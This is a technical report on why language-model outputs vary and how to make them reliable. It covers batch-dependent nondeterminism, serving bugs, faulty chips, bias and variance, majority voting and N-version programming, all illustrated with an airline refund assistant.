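*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that the calculations a language model performs to produce text normally involve no race between the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) to add their numbers first. Engineers used to blame such a race for the order of the additions, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time.

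To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which changes as people come and go. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone, the kernel splits its sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each unit takes whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in turn. The two totals can differ in the last digits, so a customer's reply may depend on how many other people are writing to the airline at that moment.

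Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

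In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with ordinary user prompts. They ran 350 requests through a smaller model one at a time, then again under load, and compared the first 512 tokens of each reply. The replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most matched very little after it.

Most of these differences are harmless, as when one answer says "Queens" and another says "New York City" and both are true. But if the assistant's scores for "refundable" and "non-refundable" are almost equal, the load on the server can change which one it picks, and so whether a customer gets any money. Server load can also make a replay test unreliable, because an error that occurred under heavy load may not recur when the server is less busy.

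### The price of repeatable output

Kernels that ignore batch size are slower because they can't use the best method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a small model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% on SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a server handling 11 requests. Its speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when just one request needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

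Engineers have since found ways to pay less:

- Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recompute it in blocks of a fixed size and discard whatever doesn't match. More than half of requests need no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check.
- Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold the batch size constant. Their system reads each prompt alone, then fills empty places in the batch with padding while it writes. One writing step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding.
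- The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for both training and use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, puts the extra cost at "minimal" but gives no overall figure.

In 2026, deterministic output is widely supported in software but still optional. SGLang and a rival program, vLLM, both have a switch for it, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta in November 2026. In January, Gond and colleagues judged that engineers mostly used deterministic output only for debugging and verification, as LMSYS recommended when it released its version.

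The switch doesn't always work, either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both programs' deterministic modes by checking whether the models' raw scores matched to the last bit. The tests varied the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt, whether it read a passage or wrote it, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four set-ups passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma 3 4B. vLLM's list of tested models includes the Llama series but not Gemma 3, so an airline should check that list and then test its own model. Qin and colleagues' own system passed every comparison, and they proved mathematically that its results are repeatable under stated assumptions. It runs more slowly than the standard modes.

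Even when the switch works, it covers only one installation. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee identical output across different chips, kernel versions or number formats. The number of GPUs a model is split across can also change its output at temperature zero, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. If the airline's vendor moves the assistant to new hardware, its replies may change even if the model stays the same.

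### Faults in serving software

The variations described so far occur in systems that work as their builders intended. Bugs in the serving software can cause variations that look much the same from outside. In August and September 2025, three such bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how long they took to find.

The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

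On 25 August, a faulty setting on Google-designed chips (TPUs) began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users writing in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug was the hardest to trace. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem. In late August, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the original problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

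Anthropic's tests before release missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a benchmark that scores only final results doesn't record those mistakes. The test scores were also noisy enough to hide a small decline, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic discovered the bugs through users' complaints, which began in early August and at first looked like the usual grumbling. By late August, they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Since the bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, users' reports contradicted one another.

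The errors were systematic because they depended on conditions such as the server, the chip and the batch size. Users could not see those conditions, and Anthropic wrote that the result looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic fixed or rolled back the faults in September. It also added a check for unexpected characters, built tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

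### Faulty chips

A chip can also compute a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that the error-correcting codes that protect data do not catch it. Its experiments injected intermittent faults into the training of small language models on a single GPU and found that faults in one place could seriously disrupt the training.

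How often it happens is less certain. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes to Meta, the owner of Facebook, a finding that about one in 1,000 of its machines was affected, and says to expect an event every one to two weeks in large training runs. Both figures are second-hand, and the second is for thousands of chips working together for weeks. Neither gives a failure rate for a customer's refund request.

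*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulations that injected faults into the circuits of a GPU of the kind used in production, using more than three million hours of simulator time. The faults turned some results into zeros, infinities or values that were not numbers. Other results had flipped bits, usually more than one. Testing software by flipping one bit at a time would therefore miss much of the corruption a faulty chip can cause.

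For the airline, the practical sign of a bad chip is that wrong answers cluster on one machine. Without deterministic serving, healthy machines also return different outputs for the same request, which makes a bad chip much harder to detect. With it, two healthy machines with the same chips and software should return the same bits, so any mismatch is worth investigating.

### Bias and variance

After this search, an engineer may still want to know how much of the error changes from run to run at all. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

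error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, so it persists across runs. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose an airline owes a customer €200 and its assistant offers €230, €240, €250, €260 and €270 in five runs. The average is €250, so the squared bias is 50², or 2,500. The variance is 200, and the average squared error is 2,700. Variance accounts for only about 7% of the error, so making the answers more consistent would barely reduce it.

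Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models and called variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". A multiple-choice answer has no squared distance in euros, so they used a version based on probabilities:

E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over all runs. CE is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the right answer, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. The team sampled Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most questions. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

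Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, which alone could have explained the result, so for the science questions and software repairs the team split each question's runs into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a substantially larger share of their errors. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, raised accuracy and slightly reduced variance's share for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a warning sign even where a generous limit on reasoning helps.

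Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the larger ones made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Variance's share of the error fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. The share can rise without larger models becoming more erratic in absolute terms, if their bias falls faster than their variance.

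Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only in part. They tested models from 2025, and later ones such as GPT-6 Astra have become much more consistent on business tasks. The main tests also had clear right answers, and they accept that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong target. The multiple-choice runs differed in their worked examples as well as in the random draws, so some of the measured variance is sensitivity to the prompt, which deterministic serving would not remove.

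### A diagnostic order

For the refund assistant, an engineer could work through the causes as follows.

1. **Compare the logs of a good run and a bad one.** Find the first difference. If the fare-rule store returned different rules, or the vendor had changed the model, the inputs explain the variation.
2. **Fix the sampling.** Set the temperature to zero or fix the seed, then replay the request with recorded tool results. If the answers now agree, sampling was probably the cause. Rare branches need many replays: fifty would have missed the "New York City" version of Feynman's birth about two times in three.
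3. **Control the load.** Run the request alone, then amid normal traffic, and then with deterministic serving switched on. Variation that appears only in traffic and disappears with the switch points to batch-dependent rounding. A customer who rents the model usually has to ask the vendor to do this.
4. **Sort the failures by server, chip type, software version and date.** A cluster after a release suggests a bug, and the engineer can restore the old version to see whether it goes away.
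5. **Move the work to another machine.** If the errors stay with the old machine under identical software, test its chips and take it out of service.

Any error that still occurs on every run after all five steps is bias, and the engineer should look for its cause in the model, the instructions or the design.

### What determinism leaves unchanged

A system that always gives the same output for the same input will also repeat its mistakes. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. The refund assistant's date fault, for example, would still occur with deterministic serving.

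Repeatability also applies only to identical requests. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of a certain kind of request wrong when the seed varies. With a fixed seed, it gives each exact message the same answer every time, but about one message in ten still gets a wrong answer. Customers with the same problem rarely type the same words, and the tests on rewording showed that a change of phrase alone can turn a success into a failure. Replaying one message a hundred times with one seed is in effect running it once, so a tester who wants to know how the assistant will perform for a hundred customers has to vary both the seed and the wording.

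## Repeating a task and taking a vote

A simple remedy for random errors is to run the task several times and take the most common answer. Engineers applied this kind of voting to hardware outputs decades before anyone tried it with a language model, and much of the arithmetic applies to both.

### Three modules and a voter

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) works out the arithmetic of triple redundancy for computers in spacecraft and military equipment, which nobody could repair while they ran. The computer contains three identical copies of each part, or module, and a voting circuit passes on whatever output at least two copies agree on. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed the idea earlier and called the circuit a "majority organ".

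Suppose each module works with probability R and the three fail independently. The trio works if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. Any one of the three can be the one that fails, so the probability of exactly two working is 3R²(1 − R). Together these give

R_trio = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If each module works 99% of the time, the trio works 99.97% of the time. The vote fails only when at least two modules fail, so if each module has a small failure probability e, the trio's is about 3e². If each module works only 50% of the time, the trio is no more reliable than a single module, and below 50% it is less reliable.

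Reliability also depends on where engineers put the voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which gives it a 37% chance of finishing. Three such computers with one vote at the end would do worse, at 31%. If the engineers divide the computer into 60 modules and triple each one, the chance rises to 95%, because each module is far more reliable than the whole computer and the vote corrects its errors before they reach the next module. But voters can fail too, so further division eventually adds more failures than it prevents. If the voting circuits for each module work 99.9% of the time, reliability peaks at about 1,000 modules.

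### Voting on runs of one model

With a language model, three runs of the same request replace the three modules. Wang and colleagues introduced this method as "self-consistency". Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report in *The Six Sigma Agent* that it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

The two invented refund assistants, A and B, show when voting works. In this example, each request has only two possible answers, refund or refuse. A has a 95% chance of being right on every request, so a majority of three runs is right with probability 3(0.95)² − 2(0.95)³, or 99.3%. Its error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and the airline's 500 wrong decisions a month fall to about 73. B is always right on nine tenths of requests and has a 50% chance of being right on the rest. A majority of three runs is also right only 50% of the time on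 those remaining requests, so B stays at 95% overall however many runs the airline pays for.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If the assistant gets a certain request right 40% of the time, a majority vote over three runs is right about 35% of the time, and one over 101 runs about 2%. Voting reduces variance but doesn't correct bias, so no number of votes will fix the date fault.

Voting therefore depends on two conditions. The first is that the right answer must be the most likely one, though its probability doesn't always have to be above 50%. If a customer is owed €212 and the assistant gives that sum 40% of the time, but spreads its mistakes over dozens of other sums, €212 will still win a large enough vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that as runs of one model increase, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer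 is the most common one.

The other condition is that errors must be independent between runs. Fresh random draws on one request can meet it, but over a whole set of requests the errors cluster on the hard ones. If one run fails, the request is probably hard, and the next run is more likely to fail as well. With a correlation of ρ between runs, the votes of N runs vary as much as those of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

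independent runs. A's errors have a correlation of 0 and B's a correlation of 0.47, so nine runs of B are worth fewer than two independent ones. Patel and colleagues put the figure for repeated runs of a single model at about 0.4.

Real test sets mix requests that voting helps with requests that it harms. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, analyses how accuracy changes as the votes increase. If a single run gets a request right with probability q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on that request by

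C(2n+1, n+1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

The last factor is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks quickly when q is near 0 or 1 and slowly when q is near 0.5, so extra runs keep changing the accuracy on items near 0.5 long after it has levelled off on the others. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of the items have a q of 0.8 and 40% have a q of 0.3. Accuracy is 60% with one run, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five. It then falls back towards 60%, because the items at 0.3 are closer to 0.5 and take longer to settle on the wrong answer.

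A good result from a vote of three runs therefore doesn't guarantee a better one from a vote of nine. Liu proves that testers who run each item five times can estimate the accuracy of votes of up to five runs. Estimates for larger votes depend on assumptions about how q varies between items.

### Stopping when one answer leads

Running every request the same number of times wastes money on easy ones. *EMS* (2026) describes a system that collects votes one at a time and stops when the remaining votes can no longer change the majority. If the airline plans five runs of assistant A, the first three will all be right 86% of the time, and in those cases it can skip the other two.

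A stricter rule is to keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the vote can end at 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this rule from sequential testing, where statisticians decide after each observation whether they need another.

To find how often the rule picks the right answer, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the rival k ahead. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which means that it also gives the odds of the right answer winning:

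P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For assistant A with k = 2, the probability is 99.7%, and the airline needs 2.2 runs per request on average. It therefore makes fewer errors than with a fixed vote of three and pays for fewer runs.

In a task of s steps, where one mistake ruins the result, every vote has to succeed:

P(all s steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has almost no chance of completing a million steps on its own. Repeating each step and taking a vote sharply increases that chance.

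| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of a million right steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the chance of a wrong step by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 here. Raising k by one therefore allows a task about 99 times as long with the same overall chance of success, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of s. The number of model calls grows roughly as s × k, so the million-step task with k = 4 needs about 4.1 million calls.

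As with the hardware, voting works far better on small parts. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a run of 1,000 steps is flawless about once in 23,000 attempts, so the right answer would hardly ever appear twice in a vote on whole runs. Giving each call 1,000 steps instead of one makes the million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive, according to the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues.

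### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER based on these formulas and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

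MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. The calls leave out the earlier history of the game, so the model does not have to keep track of a long record.

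The team first tested several models on a sample of steps and used the formulas to estimate what each would cost over the full task. The cheapest proprietary choice was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. With this model, a 95% chance of success required k = 3. The team generated the first vote on each step at temperature zero and the others at 0.1. The software threw away any reply that reached 750 tokens without finishing or broke the required format, and requested a new one.

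The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of votes, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. The same votes would also have given a perfect solution under the weaker rule that the first answer to reach three votes wins.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. In some replies, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies recorded the illegal result in two different ways. Because the software compared the move and the position together, it split the votes for this wrong move between two answers. The team later drew more samples and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing. They could not explain why a few steps were much harder for the model than others that looked just like them.

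Rejecting bad replies mattered because of those few steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. But long replies were so rare that rejecting them barely changed the average error rate and would not have changed k. Rejecting bad replies did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate and errors were independent, there should have been one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and far fewer when it rejected both.

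A likely explanation is that rambling and broken formatting are signs that the model has trouble with a particular position and may well fail on it again. In one such reply, the model treated a disk underneath another as movable, listed three legal moves where the strategy allows for only one, and kept going back over the contradiction until it ran out of space. A vote with k = 3 easily corrects an isolated error but not a step on which most replies are wrong, so even a filter that hardly affects the average can keep the whole run from failing.

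### How far the result reaches

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The team supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step was tiny and had exactly one right answer, so software could compare answers character by character. The team also knew the right answer to every step in advance and could measure p before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the same puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model could follow instructions a million times in a row, and the result is convincing on that question.

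They also tried a version in which the model itself divides the task into parts and votes on how to divide it. As they raised k, its score on multiplication reached 100% for two five-digit numbers and about 95% for two six-digit numbers. This version doesn't need a supplied strategy, but the problems still have exact answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of the more general principle that a long chain of reasoning becomes reliable if something checks each link. The paper cautions that its theory assumes definite checks, whereas MAKER relies on random repetition.

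In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried step-by-step voting on a less uniform puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps n red and n blue pieces on a single row of squares, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With the strategy supplied and k = 3, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

The failures came from a handful of hard steps. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded about 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero for most steps but above 50% for a few, and on those steps more votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Puzzle length mattered much less. With the same voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at n = 14, none at n = 15, 96% at n = 16 and none at n = 17.

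Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for several independent answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model plays out eight moves at a time, both from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the move at the disputed step by a vote among the remaining sequences. A position that confuses the model at the start of a sequence is often easier for it to handle partway through. LEAD raised o4-mini's success at n = 13 from zero to 76%, but used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. It also relies on disagreement to identify the hard steps. On the largest puzzles, the first answers often all agreed on the same wrong move, and Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 answers per step to get one that differed.

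But Pushkin and Abbé's test left out MAKER's format check, which rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. On the hardest Checkers Jumping steps they inspected, the models mostly dropped or added a piece in a long row of one colour. A similar check on the number of pieces would have caught those errors. They consider it unclear how much rejecting suspicious replies can help with systematic errors, and they didn't try it. They also suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent the miscounting.

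Voting has helped much less with agents that use websites, where several actions may be acceptable and the agent isn't given a strategy. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, propose several actions at each step and chose the most common one.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
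|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks take more steps, voting made the agent perform worse. Lee and colleagues think the most likely cause is that proposals with the same meaning but different wording split the vote, even though another model had grouped equivalent actions before the count. A weak agent may also favour the wrong action at many steps, and voting would then pick that action even if the count were perfect. The figures come from a single run graded by a model, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but performance fell with each of the three increases.

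Programming has the same difficulty, because two correct programs rarely match. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples added only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 0.5 on a test of calling software functions.

The boldest claim for business use comes from Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. They split invoice checks, customer-support routing and contract analysis into small actions, and had several models vote on each. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, using models that individually err 5% of the time. That figure deserves little trust, because they put the correlation between errors of different model families at about 0.08, and at that level their own bound allows an error rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. They also state that an 11-run version would tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but they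 made an algebra mistake. The correct solution for 13 runs shows that their bound guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

### Choosing how to vote

The best rule for the refund assistant depends on whether the assistant behaves more like A or B. The table assumes that each request has two possible answers and that runs are independent.

| Rule | Runs per request | A: wrong | A: sent to staff | B: wrong | B: sent to staff |
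|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.7% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| First to lead by two | 2.2 on average | 0.3% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Five must agree, or staff decide | up to 5 | under 0.001% | 23% | 0.3% | 9.4% |

The airline wanted at least 99.5% of requests free of serious failures and no more than 10% referred to staff. A meets both limits if the airline waits for a lead of two. B meets them only if the airline refers every split vote to staff. A real assistant will combine both patterns and will also get some requests wrong nearly every time, which no rule in the table can catch. The airline can estimate the mixture by running a set of test requests at least five times each. It should also cap the number of runs, because waiting for a lead takes the most runs on coin-toss requests and doesn't make those answers more reliable.

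Voting belongs at steps where the answer is short and an error would affect later steps. The airline could split a refund into finding the booking, choosing the fare rule, working out the deadline and deciding the sum. It could then use a vote to choose the fare rule, because that step takes judgement, and use ordinary code for the date arithmetic. The repeated runs should only read data, and the system should send the payment once, after the vote. Otherwise five runs may send five refunds. Each run also needs its own random draws rather than a shared seed.

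Answers are easiest to compare if the assistant fills in fields for the decision, the sum and the rule number before writing its letter to the customer. If the answer has to be free text, software needs to group replies that mean the same thing. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gives a prompt that tells a model to sort the answers by meaning, count each group and return the largest. Patel and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and group answers whose similarity is at least 0.85. Their method takes less computation, but it may put "refund €240" and "refund €420" in the same group, so the airline should test it on pairs of answers that differ only in a figure or a "not".

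Costs rise almost in proportion to the number of runs. On WebArena-Lite, ten proposals per step cost nearly ten times as much as one and added 4.4 percentage points, but five proposals achieved most of that gain. Lee and colleagues had a model choose between the proposals only when the votes were close, which beat plain voting and used fewer tokens. Calling that model at every step sometimes overturned a correct consensus. Running the votes in parallel limits the delay, but the system still has to wait for the slowest reply. Patel and colleagues found that five parallel runs took about 47% longer than one.

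## When redundant copies make the same mistake

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement. One supplied data to the flight computer while the other, with identical hardware and software, ran as a backup. The backup stopped first and the active unit almost immediately afterwards, so the computer had no working unit to switch to.

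Both units stopped at the same step, converting a quantity called the horizontal bias into an integer, because the value on Ariane 5's trajectory was too large to fit. Engineers had carried the software over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. They had protected four of the seven variables at risk but not this one, because they believed it could never get that large. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after liftoff.

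The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a component burns out in one unit, the other unit will almost certainly still work, so switching to it is sensible. But a design error is in both units from the start, and here the rule shut down what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

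When several redundant parts fail on the same input, engineers call it a common-mode failure. It limits any scheme based on copies, which is why a majority vote across repeated runs can't correct the refund assistant's date fault. The obvious remedy is to use versions that differ.

### Separate teams, one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The computer runs every version on each input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's assumption that versions fail independently. By then, engineers were already relying on pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals around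 Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that redundancy would allow each version to be less reliable, and someone had suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

These arguments assume that separately written programs fail independently, like the three modules in the arithmetic of triple redundancy.

Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment, and was then run on a million more. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and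 on some tests eight of the 27 failed at once.

The students had instructions not to discuss the project, but when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let d be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

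P(both fail) = mean(d²) = mean(d)² + variance(d)

If versions failed independently, the probability of two failing together would be only mean(d)². Suppose versions fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input is equally hard, two versions fail together on one input in 10,000. If all the failures fall on the hardest 2% of inputs, where each version has a 50% chance of failing, two versions fail together on one input in 200. Teams that never speak to each other can therefore still produce common-mode failures. The calculation also suggests using two development methods that have trouble with different inputs, because a covariance then replaces the variance, and a covariance can be zero or negative.

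### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Few organisations could afford to write the same program three times, but extra versions are now cheap to produce with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave these agents the original anti-missile specification. The researchers combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidates, of which 48 passed 200 entry tests. They then ran all 48 on the same million random inputs.

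To find how many shared failures independence predicts, let p_i be the share of inputs on which program i fails. The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P(two or more) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i Π_{j≠i}(1 − p_j)

The chance that at least two programs fail on the same input is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, this gives about 115 expected shared failures. Ron and colleagues counted 429, which is 29 standard deviations above the prediction.

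Using several programming languages didn't remove the problem. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, we would expect fewer than three shared failures, but there were 419. The 17 Rust programs and the 18 Python programs also had 419 shared failures each.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) lie almost on a straight line. A circle of radius 1 encloses them, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If the given radius is 2, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

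Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake looks more like a tempting shortcut than an ambiguity. A rarer disagreement came from the wording, which didn't specify how to measure an angle. Two readings were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers.

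### What voting in threes achieved

Ron and colleagues next formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often a majority of each group failed.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

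The mean number of failures fell by two thirds, but the 95th percentile (the number of failures that 95% of programs or groups don't exceed) barely moved. Both results would follow if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and their other failures hardly overlapped, which fits the published counts. Any trio with at least two of those 18 programs would fail on all 419 inputs because the wrong answer wins the vote. About 31% of trios include at least two of them, so the 95th percentile can't fall below 419.

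The worst program failed 10,469 times, but mostly on inputs that no other program got wrong, so the other two members of a trio could outvote it. Single programs averaged 387 failures, and that program alone accounts for 218 of them. The other 47 averaged about 173, and the trios' 131 is only a quarter lower. Voting therefore protected very well against a bad program that nobody had spotted, but only weakly against mistakes that many programs shared.

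None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs. A buyer who had known this could have used one of them and skipped the vote. But all 48 programs had passed the 200 entry tests, so the buyer could not have used those tests to choose among them.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

Measuring how much voting usually helps requires more than one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total. The remaining programs had an average probability of 0.88 of passing every test for a problem. A majority vote raised this to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five.

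The team also calculated what voting would have achieved if the same programs had failed independently. They then divided the actual gain by the possible one:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of one version)

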